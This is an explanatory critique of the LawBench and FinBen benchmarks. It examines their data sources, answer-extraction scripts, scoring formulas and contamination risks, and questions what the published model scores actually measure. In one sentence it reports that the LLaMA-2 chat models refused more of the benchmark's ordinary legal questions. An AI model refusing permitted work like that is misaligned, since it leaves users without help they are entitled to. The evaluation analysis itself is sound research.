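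The questions and answers for the consultation task come from Hualv, a legal advice website. Each answer gives advice and the legal provision behind it. Fei and colleagues don't say who wrote the answers or whether a lawyer checked them, so the quality of the answers depends on the website.

The data for the scenario task came from a GitHub project that gave ChatGPT the text of legal provisions and had it write a short scenario, a question and an answer for each. Fei and colleagues selected by hand 5,000 pairs with accurate answers, then used the items for 252 core provisions as the test. In the example, a company's board decides to appoint one of its directors to serve as manager too, and the question is which provision allows this. The gold answer is Article 114 of the Company Law.

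The scenario does little more than restate the article with "a company" added. A client's story would include irrelevant facts, omit important ones and not use the statute's wording. The task therefore tests recognition of a paraphrased provision more than analysis of a situation, although LawBench places it at the applying level. The answer is also out of date, because the provision has had a different number under the revised Company Law since July 2024.

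ChatGPT was also one of the 51 models that Fei and colleagues tested, which could have favoured it in two ways. The metric for this task, ROUGE-L, rewards shared wording, and ChatGPT would tend to word its answers as it had worded the gold answers. Human reviewers also kept only the pairs that ChatGPT had got right, which may have removed difficult provisions more often than easy ones. However, ChatGPT had the provision in front of it when it wrote each question, and had to recall it from memory during the test.

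The scores suggest that any advantage was small. ChatGPT beat GPT-4 on this task, 31.3 to 27.5, as it did on only one other task, but several much smaller Chinese models scored higher than ChatGPT. A broader concern is that the test leaves out the provisions ChatGPT handled badly, so the questions are easier for every model than a set drawn from the whole law would be.

### One judgment, several tasks

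The court records come from China Judgments Online, a website of the Supreme People's Court. In *CAIL2018*, Xiao, Zhong and colleagues (2018) started with 5,730,302 criminal documents and kept 2,676,075 judgments. Chinese judgments follow a standard layout, so pattern-matching rules could extract the law articles, charges and prison term from the result without anyone labelling the cases by hand. The section on the facts became the input.

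To make the predictions easier, Xiao and colleagues kept only cases with a single defendant, so the data doesn't test how to divide blame among members of a gang. They also removed charges and articles that occurred fewer than 30 times, such as insulting the national flag. The ten most common charges still cover 79% of the remaining cases, and the ten least common cover 0.12%. If LawBench's samples of 500 follow the same distribution, each has about 395 cases involving the ten most common charges and at most one involving the ten least common.

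This imbalance already affected results in 2018. One of the simple programs that Xiao and colleagues tested predicted the charge with 97.6% accuracy, but it found only 21.4% of the cases on average when each charge had equal weight, so it was good at common crimes and poor at rare ones.

LawBench also left the first 102 articles of the Criminal Law out of its gold answers, because they don't define particular crimes. Some of them do affect sentences, though, such as Article 67, on offenders who turn themselves in. A court may well cite Article 67, but the gold answer won't contain it, so a model that correctly names it will lose precision.

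One of LawBench's published examples concerns a villager named Sun. According to the prosecutors, in July 2014 Sun climbed over the wall of a neighbour, Zhang, smashed a television and a stereo, burned some clothes, and punched Zhang in the face when Zhang came home and tried to stop him. The damage came to 1,580 yuan. In October Sun sent Zhang a message threatening to break in again, and Zhang's brother-in-law called the police. Sun later paid compensation, and Zhang forgave him. The court convicted Sun of illegally entering a residence and sentenced him to four months.

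Fei and colleagues use this case for predicting the sentence with the article's text. With the prompts of the other tasks, the same judgment would produce these items:

| Task | What the model receives | Gold answer |
|---|---|---|
| Article | Facts and charge | Article 245 of the Criminal Law |
| Charge | Facts | Illegal intrusion into a residence |
| Prison term | Facts and charge | 4 months |
| Prison term with article | Facts, charge, and the number and text of Article 245 | 4 months |

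The table follows the printed prompts, which differ from the paper's descriptions. Fei and colleagues write that the model finds the article from the facts alone and is given the article number when it predicts the charge. They wanted to imitate how judges reason, from the facts to the article, the charge and then the sentence. But the printed prompt for the article task already includes the charge. A model that has memorized that Article 245 covers illegal intrusion can answer without using the facts about Sun, so this applying task is partly a memory test.

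The charge task requires more judgement. The facts also describe destroying property and hitting someone, so a model might reasonably add a second charge. The gold answer lists only the charge of which the court convicted Sun, so a model that added a second would get an F1 of 0.67 for the case.

Fei and colleagues excluded death and life sentences from the prison-term tasks, which makes sense because the score measures how many months a prediction is off. The tasks therefore don't cover the most serious cases, where a wrong prediction would matter most.

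The average input for the article task is about 600 characters, but the longest has more than 22,000. Fei and colleagues kept only the first 2,048 tokens of each prompt, tokens being the fragments of text that a model processes. The task that supplies the article's text puts it at the end of the prompt, so in the longest cases the model would not see it.

### A real sentence as the gold answer

A court's decision is a good standard for the article and the charge, because the law usually determines the answer and a court has more authority to give it than a group of annotators.

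A prison term, however, has no single correct value. Article 245 allows up to three years in prison or criminal detention, a shorter form of custody that lasts one to six months. The gold answer for Sun is four months, but two months or a year would also have been lawful. Nobody gave the same files to several judges to see how much their sentences would vary. For the Financial PhraseBank, by contrast, readers can see how often the annotators disagreed.

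The model also has less information than the judge. Fei and colleagues acknowledge that judges consider a defendant's personal situation and the social impact of the crime. Judgments have separate sections for the parties, the facts and the court's reasoning. Xiao and colleagues used only the facts as input, so the model would not see an earlier conviction that appeared only in the section on the parties. The court also wrote the account of the facts after deciding the case, and may have stressed the details that supported the decision. In this respect, predicting a sentence from that account is easier than predicting it from the evidence before trial.

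Some error in predicting prison terms is therefore unavoidable. The best simple program of 2018, trained on more than 1.7 million cases, predicted the charge with 98% accuracy but the prison term with only 78%. Better programs would narrow this gap, but they probably could not close it using only the facts of the case.

A model that does well on this task can roughly predict the sentences Chinese courts impose for a given set of facts, which could help a defence lawyer tell a client what to expect. A high score is not evidence that the sentences are fair. If courts punished migrants more harshly than local people for the same crime, a model that copied the pattern would score higher than one that treated both groups equally.

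Courts also make mistakes. *AR-BENCH* (2026) has models detect, classify and correct errors in Chinese judgments. On LawBench, by contrast, a model that disagreed with a mistaken court would lose marks.

*ChJGBench* (2026), which tests whether models can write judgments, lists further limits of court records as test material. Unpublished cases are missing and may differ from published ones. Judicial standards change, while the test cases stay the same. Contamination is another risk, and a serious one for LawBench. *PoliLegalLM* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) drew on a pool of 86.4 million judgment documents to train a legal model, and that pool could easily include both the facts and the results of some LawBench cases.

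According to *Overview of CAIL2018* (2018), the competition's organisers waited until every team had submitted its final model before collecting 35,922 new documents for the last round of testing, so no model could have seen them in training. LawBench's cases have been public since 2023, so models trained since then could have seen them.

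## LawBench: what the scores measure

Fei and colleagues ran 51 models on LawBench in 2023. Twenty were multilingual, 22 came from developers who focused on Chinese, and nine were legal models fine-tuned on Chinese legal text. The researchers tested each model zero-shot and then with one worked example in the prompt. They limited prompts to 2,048 tokens and replies to 1,024.

GPT-4 had the highest zero-shot average, 52.35, and ChatGPT came second with 42.15. Qwen-7B-Chat led the Chinese-oriented models with 37.00, and Fuzi-Mingcha led the legal ones with 33.05. The scores on individual tasks are less orderly:

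| Model | Case analysis (accuracy) | Reading comprehension (F1 on words) | Prison term (log distance) | Legal advice (ROUGE-L) | Average of 20 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 48.6 | 56.50 | 82.62 | 19.65 | 52.35 |
| ChatGPT | 27.4 | 53.75 | 78.75 | 17.45 | 42.15 |
| Qwen-7B-Chat | 26.8 | 48.48 | 76.74 | 19.32 | 37.00 |
| Fuzi-Mingcha | 7.0 | 97.59 | 77.23 | 16.64 | 33.05 |
| XVERSE-13B | 0.0 | 3.47 | 75.68 | 8.85 | 13.55 |

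XVERSE-13B, a base model not trained to follow instructions, got none of the 500 case analysis questions right, yet it scored only seven points below GPT-4 at predicting prison terms. Fuzi-Mingcha was nearly perfect at reading comprehension but scored far below random guessing on case analysis. The scoring rules explain much of these uneven results.

### Scores below chance

Random guessing on the 500 four-option case questions would score about 25 on average, and usually between 21 and 29. ChatGPT's 27.4 and Qwen's 26.8 fall within that range, so they don't show any skill at analysing cases, while GPT-4's 48.6 does.

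Fuzi-Mingcha scored 7.0 because of how LawBench extracts answers. Ignorance of the law can't explain a score that low, since guessing alone would get a quarter of the questions right. For multiple-choice questions, a script searches the reply for the options. If it finds none, it counts the reply as an abstention, which earns nothing. If it finds more than one, it marks the reply wrong, so a model that wrote "A is tempting, but the answer is B" would lose the mark.

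Fei, Shen and colleagues (2024) examined the replies for the published version of the study, *LawBench*, and found that Fuzi-Mingcha tended to answer in its own words instead of choosing an option. If it did at least as well as guessing whenever it gave a single option, it gave one on at most 28% of the questions (0.07 / 0.25). Its score shows that it often failed to follow the instruction, but not how much law it knows.

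The 2024 version of LawBench covers 21 models. One of them, InternLM2-20B-Chat, a general Chinese model, scored 17.4 on case analysis with no worked example and 32.0 after seeing one. On reading comprehension, its score rose from 33.45 to 70.72. The gains probably came from seeing what an answer should look like, since one example can't teach a model much Chinese law.

LLaMA-2-Chat-70B averaged about 15 and StableBeluga2 averaged 39, although both are built on LLaMA-2-70B. The difference probably has little to do with law. Fei and colleagues found that the LLaMA models often replied partly or mostly in English, which shares almost no words with a Chinese gold answer. They had also noticed in 2023 that the LLaMA-2 chat models, which were further trained on human preferences, refused more questions.

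Extraction can also give too much credit. When a task asks how much money a crime involved, the script collects every number in the reply and gives full credit if any of them matches the gold answer. Fei and colleagues chose this rule because models often write out their whole calculation. But a model that only copied back the text about the stolen chickens, which states the total, would also get full credit. LLaMA-2-Chat-70B scored 42.4 on this task, about three times its average, and this rule may be part of the reason.

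### A prison term twice too long scores 88

For prison terms, LawBench uses what Fei and colleagues call normalised log distance. Their description is short: take the logarithm of the difference between the predicted and actual terms and scale it to lie between 0 and 1. That leaves room for more than one formula. *Towards Better Legal Reasoning LLMs* (2026) sets out what the official scoring code computes. With p for the predicted term and t for the true term, both in months:

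d = |log(p + 1) − log(t + 1)|

score = 1 − d / log 216

The number 216 is 18 years in months. A reply from which the code can't read any duration scores 0.

The court sentenced Sun, the villager who broke into a neighbour's house, to 4 months. If a model predicts 8 months, d is log(9/5), or 0.588 in natural logarithms. Dividing by log 216, which is 5.375, gives 0.109, so the score is 0.89, or 89 out of 100. A prediction of twice the actual sentence scores 88 when the sentence is one year and 87 when it is ten. Ten extra years would matter a great deal to a defendant, but the prediction loses only 13 points.

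A program that ignored the facts and always answered "12 months" would also do well. It would score 82 on Sun's case and 97 on the other published example, a local official who got 10 months for misusing village funds. It would score 81 on a three-year sentence, 71 on a five-year sentence and 58 on a ten-year one. It would score above GPT-4's average of 82.62 on every sentence between 5 and 32 months. Its average on the 500 test cases would depend on the lengths of the sentences in them. Fei and colleagues report no such baseline, and without one it is hard to tell how much of GPT-4's score comes from reading the facts.

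The formula can also be used to convert a score back into an error. If GPT-4 gave a readable term in every case, its average of 82.62 means that d averaged 0.93, which corresponds to being wrong by a factor of about 2.5. For a one-year sentence, that would be a prediction of 4 months or 32 months. ChatGPT's 78.75 corresponds to a factor of about 3.1.

The main results table in the 2023 paper shows the top two models in each of the three categories, and all six scored between 63 and 83 on this task. Such scores are easy to reach because nearly any plausible prediction lands in the upper part of the scale. For a one-year sentence, predicting no prison at all earns 52, and the score drops below 50 only when the prediction reaches about 16 years.

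The models far below that range mostly failed to give a usable number. Ziya-LLaMA-13B scored 0.97, and Fei and colleagues found meaningless characters in its replies. The task is therefore much better at separating models that state a prison term from models that don't than at separating good predictions from poor ones.

Other ways of scoring the same prediction are harsher. The CAIL2018 competition, which supplied the cases, started from the same distance d, as *Overview of CAIL2018* shows. But according to *A Survey on Legal Judgment Prediction* (2022), it then converted the distance into steps, with full marks up to 0.2 and nothing above 1. *ChJGBench*, the test in which models write judgments, scores fines by dividing the error by the larger of the two amounts and subtracting the result from 1. Applied to a defendant whom the court sentenced to 12 months, the three formulas give:

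| Predicted term | LawBench | CAIL2018 competition | ChJGBench's formula for fines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 months | 97 | 100 | 83 |
| 24 months | 88 | 40 | 50 |
| 4 months | 82 | 20 | 33 |
| 60 months | 71 | 0 | 20 |

Fei and colleagues write in the 2024 version that every task except consultation uses the official metric of its data source. This is not true for prison terms, and the changed metric makes scores look much better.

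The loose wording has also led to a second version of the metric. *Agents on the Bench* (2024), which describes a system of cooperating models for predicting sentences, takes the logarithm of one plus the difference in months and divides it by the logarithm of the largest possible difference. This is a natural reading of LawBench's description, but it gives quite different scores. With 216 months as the largest possible difference and the scale reversed so that higher is better, a prediction of 24 months for a 12-month sentence scores about 52 instead of 88. "Log distance" scores from different papers are comparable only if the papers used the same code.

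The official code also takes the first duration in months and looks for years only if it finds no months. If the prison sentence is 18 months and a model correctly answers "1 year 6 months", the code extracts 6 months and scores the answer 81. The prompt specifies an answer in months, so this penalises only models that ignore the format.

### Supplying the text of the statute

One of LawBench's prison-term tasks gives the model the text of the law article. Fei and colleagues used it to simulate retrieval, in which software looks up documents and gives them to the model along with the question. GPT-4 scored 82.62 without the text and 81.91 with it, and ChatGPT scored 78.75 without it and 76.84 with it. Fei and colleagues concluded that most models could not make use of the article, and that simple retrieval might not improve results.

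The evidence that the article text lowered scores is weak. Among the 21 models in the 2024 version, 14 scored lower with the article and 7 scored higher. If the article made no difference, a split at least this uneven would occur about one time in five. GPT-4's drop is also small compared with the variation from other test settings. Fei and colleagues first ran ChatGPT and GPT-4 with some randomness in their choice of words, and later repeated the test with the randomness set to zero. This change alone raised ChatGPT's score without the article from 78.75 to 81.54.

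The length limit can cut off the article in a long prompt, but Fei and colleagues found that only 30 of the 500 prompts with the article were longer than 2,048 characters, against 14 without it. In most of those 30 cases, the cut would have removed some or all of the article and left the facts and the charge, which is what the model gets in the other task. The limit could therefore hide a benefit in about 6% of cases, but it can't explain why the other 470 showed no gain. However, the count is in characters and the limit is in tokens. Some models split a Chinese character into two or three tokens, so for them the cut would have affected more cases.

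A simpler explanation is that the article gives little guidance on the sentence. Article 245 allows anything from a short detention to three years, and a model that knows the charge would probably guess within that range already. The sentence within that range depends on facts such as Sun's compensation payment and his neighbour's forgiveness, which the model has in both tasks. The metric also misses most of any remaining improvement. So the experiment is poor evidence about retrieval in general. A lawyer who wants to know what a statute says, for instance, would gain a lot from a model that is given the text.

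### The near-perfect reader

Fuzi-Mingcha's 97.59 on reading comprehension stands out even more because the score is an F1 on the words of the answer, so extra words lower it. In the published example, the model reads a judgment about an unpaid loan and has to say who borrowed the money, and the gold answer is two names. A correct ten-word reply that includes both names has a recall of 1 but a precision of 0.2, for an F1 of 0.33. Fei and colleagues found that Qwen-1.5-72B-Chat, a larger and newer Qwen model, beat GPT-4 on this task by 66.47 to 56.50 because its answers were shorter.

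A model therefore needs the right style as well as the right answer. Even with a worked example to copy, the best model other than Fuzi-Mingcha in the 2024 version scored only 78.46. Fuzi-Mingcha scored higher, and its makers had included collections of judicial tasks in its training data. Fei and colleagues suggest that it may have trained on similar questions and learned how the answers look, or on the test questions themselves.

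Learning the style of the answers would only make the comparison with GPT-4 unfair, as with FLUE's fine-tuned models, whereas training on the test questions would make the score worthless. A test on newly written questions about recent judgments could show which had happened, because a model's score would drop sharply if it had memorised answers but not if it had only learned the style. Fei and colleagues didn't run such a test.

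Fuzi-Mingcha's rank as the best legal model in the 2023 study depends on its reading score of 97.59, which the researchers themselves distrust. Its average of 33.05 is 0.29 points ahead of ChatLaw-13B, the next legal model, and any reading score below about 91.8 would have reversed their order. LexiLaw, a legal model with the same base model as Fuzi-Mingcha, scored 45.39 in reading. With that score, Fuzi-Mingcha would have averaged 30.4 and fallen behind both ChatLaw-13B and Wisdom-Interrogatory, another legal model.

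### Legal advice and ROUGE-L

In the published consultation example, someone asks how long the police may take to issue their report on a fatal road accident. The reference answer gives ten days from the investigation of the scene, adds the rule for hit-and-run cases, and quotes Article 62 of the accident procedures. A reply of "ten days" would be useful to the person asking. But reference answers on this task average 395 characters, so a 20-character reply would score only about 10 out of 100 even if every character appeared in the reference.

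The results fit this. On consultation in 2023, GPT-4 scored 19.65 and Wisdom-Interrogatory 20.17, although the legal model scored only 15.4 on case analysis. Fei and colleagues attributed Wisdom-Interrogatory's lead over the other legal models to how well it followed the requested format, with the answer first and the law after it. The similar consultation scores don't mean that GPT-4 and Wisdom-Interrogatory gave equally good legal advice.

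Fei and colleagues proposed replacing ROUGE-L with either a separate model trained to grade legal answers or an existing language model. Fei and several of the same co-authors used human graders for *InternLM-Law*.

ROUGE-L suits the recitation task better, because there the official wording is the right answer. Low scores are still hard to interpret, because statutes share a lot of vocabulary. ChatLaw-33B scored 11.74 even though it repeated the same legal passage whatever the question. GPT-4's 15.38 is therefore close to what a model could score without knowing the statutes. Fei and colleagues found that GPT-4 invented the text of some articles or replied as if the laws did not exist.

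### Twenty tasks in one number

Among the tasks LawBench includes in its average, GPT-4 averaged 25 on the four scored with ROUGE-L and 82 on the two about prison terms. The gap is almost no evidence of which kind of work GPT-4 did better, because a good lawyer would also score low on ROUGE-L, and a program that always answered "12 months" would score high on prison terms.

A weak model's average is partly an artefact of the formula used to score prison terms. XVERSE-13B earned more than half of its total points on the two prison-term tasks. These tasks barely separate the strong models. GPT-4, Qwen-1.5-72B-Chat and the two InternLM2 models scored within 1.4 points of each other on prison terms without the article, although one of them has only 7 billion parameters. Their scores on case analysis ranged from 17.4 to 70.4. Tasks with a wide spread of scores therefore determine the ranking,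 regardless of how much they matter to a lawyer.

In the 2024 results, Qwen-1.5-72B-Chat overtook GPT-4, averaging 56.26 against 52.35. That is a total lead of 78 points over twenty tasks, and all of it comes from four: the two sets of exam questions, finding the article that fits a court case, and naming the charge. On the other sixteen, Qwen's gains and losses cancel out almost exactly. For example, GPT-4 was much better at finding the words that signal an event, while Qwen was much better at correcting legal documents, where GPT-4 also changed sentences that were already right.

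Fei and colleagues examined GPT-4's errors and found that it handled common crimes such as theft and robbery but often missed rarer ones, including illegal logging and insurance fraud. So the change at the top of the table came mainly from knowledge of Chinese law, which is more useful to know than the average scores.

The single average also does not show how few of the tasks have a clear right answer. Stanford AIMS Lab, on its *LawBench* page, regraded Fei and colleagues' released predictions and kept only the six of twenty tasks in which the official code marks each item right or wrong. For the other fourteen, the benchmark has no score at which an answer counts as acceptable.

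### Later results and newer tests

GPT-4 and Qwen-1.5-72B-Chat date from 2023 and early 2024. Newer models' LawBench scores are harder to trust because those models may have seen the test questions in training. *Towards Better Legal Reasoning LLMs*, from November 2026, still uses three of the benchmark's twenty tasks: finding the relevant article of law, naming the charge and predicting the sentence.

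The article and charge tasks can still show differences, because a wrong article or charge loses most or all of the mark. On the sentence task, a seemingly modest rise from 83 to 90 would mean that the typical error had fallen from a factor of about 2.5 to about 1.7. A one-point gain could decide a ranking but would make very little difference to a defendant.

Newer Chinese tests put more weight on written work. ChJGBench scores the parts of a written judgment separately, including the charges, the fine and whether the defendant counts as a repeat offender, which affects the sentence. It also covers cases with several defendants, which LawBench leaves out. If a judgment omits a defendant's fine, it scores 0 for that fine. ChJGBench uses a language model to extract the charges, which avoids the brittle rules in LawBench's scripts but may introduce extraction errors.

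PLawBench relies even less on fixed answers. It has 280 tasks, some of which require a legal document of 2,500 to 3,000 characters. Another language model acts as judge, with separate marks for the conclusion, the facts, the reasoning and the law. EvalScope, a software package for running benchmarks, includes PLawBench and warns users to allow long replies, because the judge considers a cut-off document incomplete and scores it near zero. LawBench has a similar format problem. With 280 items, an accuracy of 50% would have a margin of error of about six points, which is wider than the gap between Qwen and GPT-4 on LawBench.

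In *LJPCheck*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues, including Fei and two other LawBench authors, apply functional testing to models that predict judgments. This method, borrowed from software engineering, checks one behaviour at a time. They argue that models can score well on public datasets that leave important behaviour untested, such as whether the predictions are fair. A user could test fairness by changing a detail that should make no legal difference, such as the defendant's home province, and seeing whether the predicted sentence changes.

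## FinBen: existing financial datasets rewritten as prompts

LawBench's makers turned old exam questions and court records into prompts. Xie and colleagues did the same for finance on a larger scale. FinBen has 36 datasets and 24 tasks in seven categories:

| Category | Tasks | Datasets | Test items | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information extraction | 6 | 7 | 12,399 | Mark the cause and the effect in a sentence |
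| Textual analysis | 8 | 10 | 7,500 | Decide whether a central bank favours tighter policy |
| Question answering | 3 | 4 | 4,559 | Calculate a figure from a company report |
| Text generation | 1 | 2 | 2,495 | Summarise a news article |
| Risk management | 4 | 9 | 18,036 | Judge whether a borrower is a good credit risk |
| Forecasting | 1 | 3 | 6,330 | Predict whether a share price will rise or fall |
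| Decision-making | 1 | 1 | 3,384 | Buy, sell or hold a share in simulated trading |

The first four categories test how well a model reads and writes financial text. The last three depend on customer records and market prices and raise different problems.

### Where the items came from

FinBen has three sources. The first is older datasets built for supervised learning. Domain experts wrote instructions for these so that a model could attempt the tasks zero-shot. The second is earlier suites such as *PIXIU*, whose datasets were already in prompt form. The third is three new datasets, which make up 10.32% of the items. EDTSum has 2,000 news articles to summarise, Regulations has 254 questions about European Union financial rules, and FinTrade has 3,384 items of simulated trading. More than half of the new items are therefore about trading, and only about 8% of the items in the four text categories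 are new.

Item counts can include the same sentence several times. For *PIXIU*, experts wrote ten versions of the instruction for most datasets, and the team paired every Financial PhraseBank sentence with all ten, turning 970 test sentences into 9,700 items. FinBen uses 970 items for this dataset, but for the names in loan agreements it keeps *PIXIU*'s count of 980. Li, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Are ChatGPT and GPT-4 General-Purpose Solvers for Financial Text Analytics?*, list 98 test samples from the same collection. FinBen's 980 items are therefore probably 98 sentences with ten prompts each, which gives a much larger sampling error than 980 different sentences would.

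### Three datasets as prompts

For sentiment, FinBen reuses the *PIXIU* prompt, which asks whether a statement from a financial news article is negative, positive or neutral. The prompt also contains an example, in which news of a company's shares plummeting after a scandal counts as negative. FinBen describes its tests as zero-shot, but this prompt gives the model an example of one of the three labels.

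The cause-and-effect task requires a label for every token, which here means roughly every word or punctuation mark. B-CAUSE marks the first token of a cause and I-CAUSE the rest of it, B-EFFECT and I-EFFECT do the same for an effect, and O marks everything else. Suppose the text is "Sales fell because the factory closed." A correct reply has seven lines:

| Token | Label |
|---|---|
| Sales | B-EFFECT |
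| fell | I-EFFECT |
| because | O |
| the | B-CAUSE |
| factory | I-CAUSE |
| closed | I-CAUSE |
| . | O |

A model that replied "The factory's closure caused the fall in sales" would score zero even though it had understood the sentence. The model also has to split the text into tokens itself, and its split may not match the dataset's.

The third case uses ECTSum, a collection of transcripts of earnings calls, in which company managers discuss their results with investors. The gold summaries in the original dataset are bullet points from the news agency Reuters. FinBen asks the model for a list of 0s and 1s instead of a written summary, with one digit for each sentence of the transcript and a 1 for each sentence that belongs in the summary. A transcript of 150 sentences needs 150 digits in the right order, and if the model skips one near the beginning, every later digit applies to the wrong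 sentence.

### Text results

The scores below are for three of the larger models. An asterisk marks a result that Xie and colleagues took from an earlier paper. ROUGE-1 is like ROUGE-L but counts shared words in any order.

| Task | Metric | GPT-4 | Gemini | LLaMA2-70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment (PhraseBank) | Accuracy | 0.76* | 0.77 | 0.72 |
| Central bank statements | F1 | 0.71 | 0.40 | 0.49 |
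| Does a sentence state a cause? | F1 | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.61 |
| Tagging names in news | F1 | 0.77 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| Tagging causes and effects | F1 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Labelling numbers in filings | F1 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Sums from company reports (FinQA) | Exact match | 0.63* | 0.00 | 0.06 |
| The same in conversation (ConvFinQA) | Exact match | 0.76* | 0.43 | 0.25 |
| News summaries (EDTSum) | ROUGE-1 | 0.20 | 0.39 | 0.25 |
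| Earnings-call summaries (ECTSum) | ROUGE-1 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Xie and colleagues conclude that language models are good at simple extraction and textual analysis but struggle with complex extraction, text generation and forecasting. They write that all models have trouble with ECTSum, which demands "precise label sequences".

The ECTSum scores are too low to be explained by the models' lack of ability. All sixteen models that Xie and colleagues tested scored 0.00. Even a program that answered 1 for every sentence would score above zero, because it would return the whole transcript, which shares many words with any summary of it. On BARTScore, which uses a language model to judge how well one text matches another, fourteen of the sixteen models have the same value, −5.18 (one is printed without the minus sign, probably by mistake). Different summaries would not produce identical values,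 so the scoring script probably failed to read the models' lists of labels and compared the gold summaries with empty text each time.

The same earnings calls give very different results when a model can write sentences. According to *A Survey of Large Language Models in Finance (FinLLMs)* (2024), GPT-4 could summarise them with no worked examples, but its ROUGE-1 score of 30% was clearly behind the best specialised model's 47%.

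The sentiment results are more evidence that some of FinBen's zeros come from badly formatted answers. FinGPT, a financial model fine-tuned on sentiment tasks, has an accuracy of 0.00 on the PhraseBank. This is far below what guessing would score, which suggests that the scoring script couldn't extract answers from the model's replies, as with Fuzi-Mingcha's case analysis score on LawBench.

The evidence is more mixed for tagging. Most models scored close to zero when tagging names in news, which also requires a label for each token, but GPT-4 scored 0.77, so it could produce that kind of output. However, the prompt for names supplies a list of tokens, while the prompt for causes supplies ordinary text. The end of a cause is also harder to identify than the end of a company's name, and a model can find the right event but mark one word too many. Labelling numbers in filings requires choosing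 from a large set of accounting labels, which may be too hard for a model that hasn't been trained on them. FinBen reports no equivalent of LawBench's abstention rate, which would have shown how many replies the script couldn't read.

FinBen's score of zero describes one combination of prompt, script and model. Format can matter in professional use, because if a bank passes a model's output to another program, a reply that the program can't read is useless. But the bank would soon notice the problem and change the prompt, the script or the model.

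Some of the table's figures also look like copying errors. Each of the twelve models in the main results has the same scores on tagging causes as on a separate task about comparisons in financial text. Five of them, including GPT-4 and Gemini, have the same nonzero scores on deciding whether a merger was completed as on sorting news by environmental or social issue. These tasks have little in common, so the matches are unlikely to be coincidence.

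The results for FinMA, the model that *PIXIU* introduced, support the earlier suspicion that models learn labelling conventions more than finance from fine-tuning. FinMA scored 0.88 on PhraseBank sentiment and 0.97 on gold headlines, both of which were in its training data. It scored 0.14 on sorting an accounting firm's article headlines by topic, which was not in its training data, while GPT-4 scored 0.65.

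### Scores from earlier papers

The asterisks matter most for FinQA, where the model answers questions that require arithmetic on company reports. GPT-4's 0.63 and ChatGPT's 0.58 also appear in *PIXIU*, which says that people graded some of the results for models without financial fine-tuning because those models didn't answer in the required form. It doesn't list which results. Gemini's 0.00 comes from Xie and colleagues' own run, in which an answer had to match the gold answer exactly. If the gold answer is 0.094 and a model replies "about 9.4%", its calculation is correct but it gets no credit under exact matching, whereas a person would accept the answer.

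Gemini's 0.43 on ConvFinQA also makes its 0.00 on FinQA hard to believe. Both tasks use the same kind of reports and arithmetic, though ConvFinQA spreads the reasoning over several questions. A model that can answer 43% of ConvFinQA should be able to answer at least some of FinQA. FinBen's results therefore don't show that GPT-4 was better than Gemini at FinQA, let alone by 63 points.

The borrowed scores also vary between sources. *PIXIU* cites the work by Li and colleagues as one of its sources, and a revised version of their study tests GPT-4 again on several of the same datasets:

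| Task | GPT-4 in FinBen | GPT-4 in the revised study, no examples | GPT-4 in the revised study, best prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment (accuracy) | 0.76 | 0.83 | 0.86 with five examples |
| Names in loan agreements (F1) | 0.83 | 0.36 | 0.57 with twenty examples |
| FinQA (accuracy) | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.78 with step-by-step reasoning |

For the loan agreements, *PIXIU* reports that ChatGPT and GPT-4 were given five worked examples. FinBen compares GPT-4's resulting score of 0.83 with its own zero-shot score of 0.61 for Gemini and says that GPT-4 is superior at recognising names. But the gap of 0.22 reflects a difference in prompts as well as a difference between models, and GPT-4's revised score of 0.57, with four times as many examples, would put it behind Gemini. GPT-4 may still be better at recognising names, since it also won on names in news, where Xie and colleagues ran both models.

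Within a single study, Li and colleagues raised GPT-4's FinQA accuracy by nine points just by having it write out its reasoning. Most models now reason before they answer, so scores from 2023 prompts underestimate what even that year's models could do.

### News headlines as gold summaries

For EDTSum, Xie and colleagues selected and cleaned 2,000 articles from a news dataset published in 2021, and used each article's headline as the gold summary. The prompt asks for the main ideas and crucial details in a shorter text, which describes a summary better than a headline, so a model can easily lose marks by following it. For example, a 60-word summary that contains 10 words of a 21-word headline gets a ROUGE-1 score of 2 × 10 / (60 + 21), or 0.25.

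Reche, Linhares-Pontes and Torres-Moreno (2025), in *Financial News Summarization*, tested a range of methods on the same data, with an instruction to write one short sentence. Simply copying the first sentence of each article did about as well as GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model:

| Method | ROUGE-1 | Trained on EDTSum headlines? |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, in FinBen | 0.20 | No |
| First sentence of the article | 0.247 | No |
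| GPT-4o mini | 0.254 | No |
| Mistral-7B | 0.226 | No |
| Mistral-7B after fine-tuning | 0.514 | Yes |

One of their examples shows how fine-tuning changed Mistral's summaries. The article is a regulatory notice in which the investment firm Farallon Capital Management discloses its dealings in shares of Aon, an insurance broker, on 12 April 2021. Before fine-tuning, Mistral wrote that Farallon had bought 24,000 shares and gave the size of its new holding. After fine-tuning, it wrote "Form 8.3 - Aon PLC". This matched the reference headline, so it earned a perfect score on every metric, although an investor would learn almost nothing from it. Reche and colleagues call the fine-tuned summary unusable.

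One example can't show how much of the gain came from style. Writing a good headline also requires picking out the most important fact, and fine-tuning may have improved that skill too. Human readers could compare the summaries from before and after fine-tuning, or researchers could prompt an untuned model to write a headline in the style of a news agency. If that prompt closed most of the gap, the gain would be mostly style.

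The Regulations questions have a similar problem. They concern the EU's rules on derivatives that banks trade directly with each other, and the dataset links each question to the relevant articles of law. The prompt is "Please answer following questions", and the score, as in LawBench's consultation task, is the overlap with a reference answer. Xie and colleagues write that GPT-4 shows broad knowledge here, but it scored 0.11 on ROUGE-1, while LLaMA2-7B-chat, a far smaller and weaker model, scored 0.24. The smaller model also led by 0.65 to 0.62 on BERTScore, which is meant to compare meaning instead of exact words. It is far more likely that the metrics fail to measure knowledge of European derivatives law than that LLaMA2-7B-chat knew more of it than GPT-4.

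### The FinLLM Challenge

Xie and colleagues also used FinBen's data in a 2024 contest, the FinLLM Challenge, for which 35 teams registered. The tasks were classifying sentences as claims or supporting premises, summarising news articles from the EDTSum dataset, and trading a single stock. Each task came with training data, including 8,000 articles with headlines for the summarising task.

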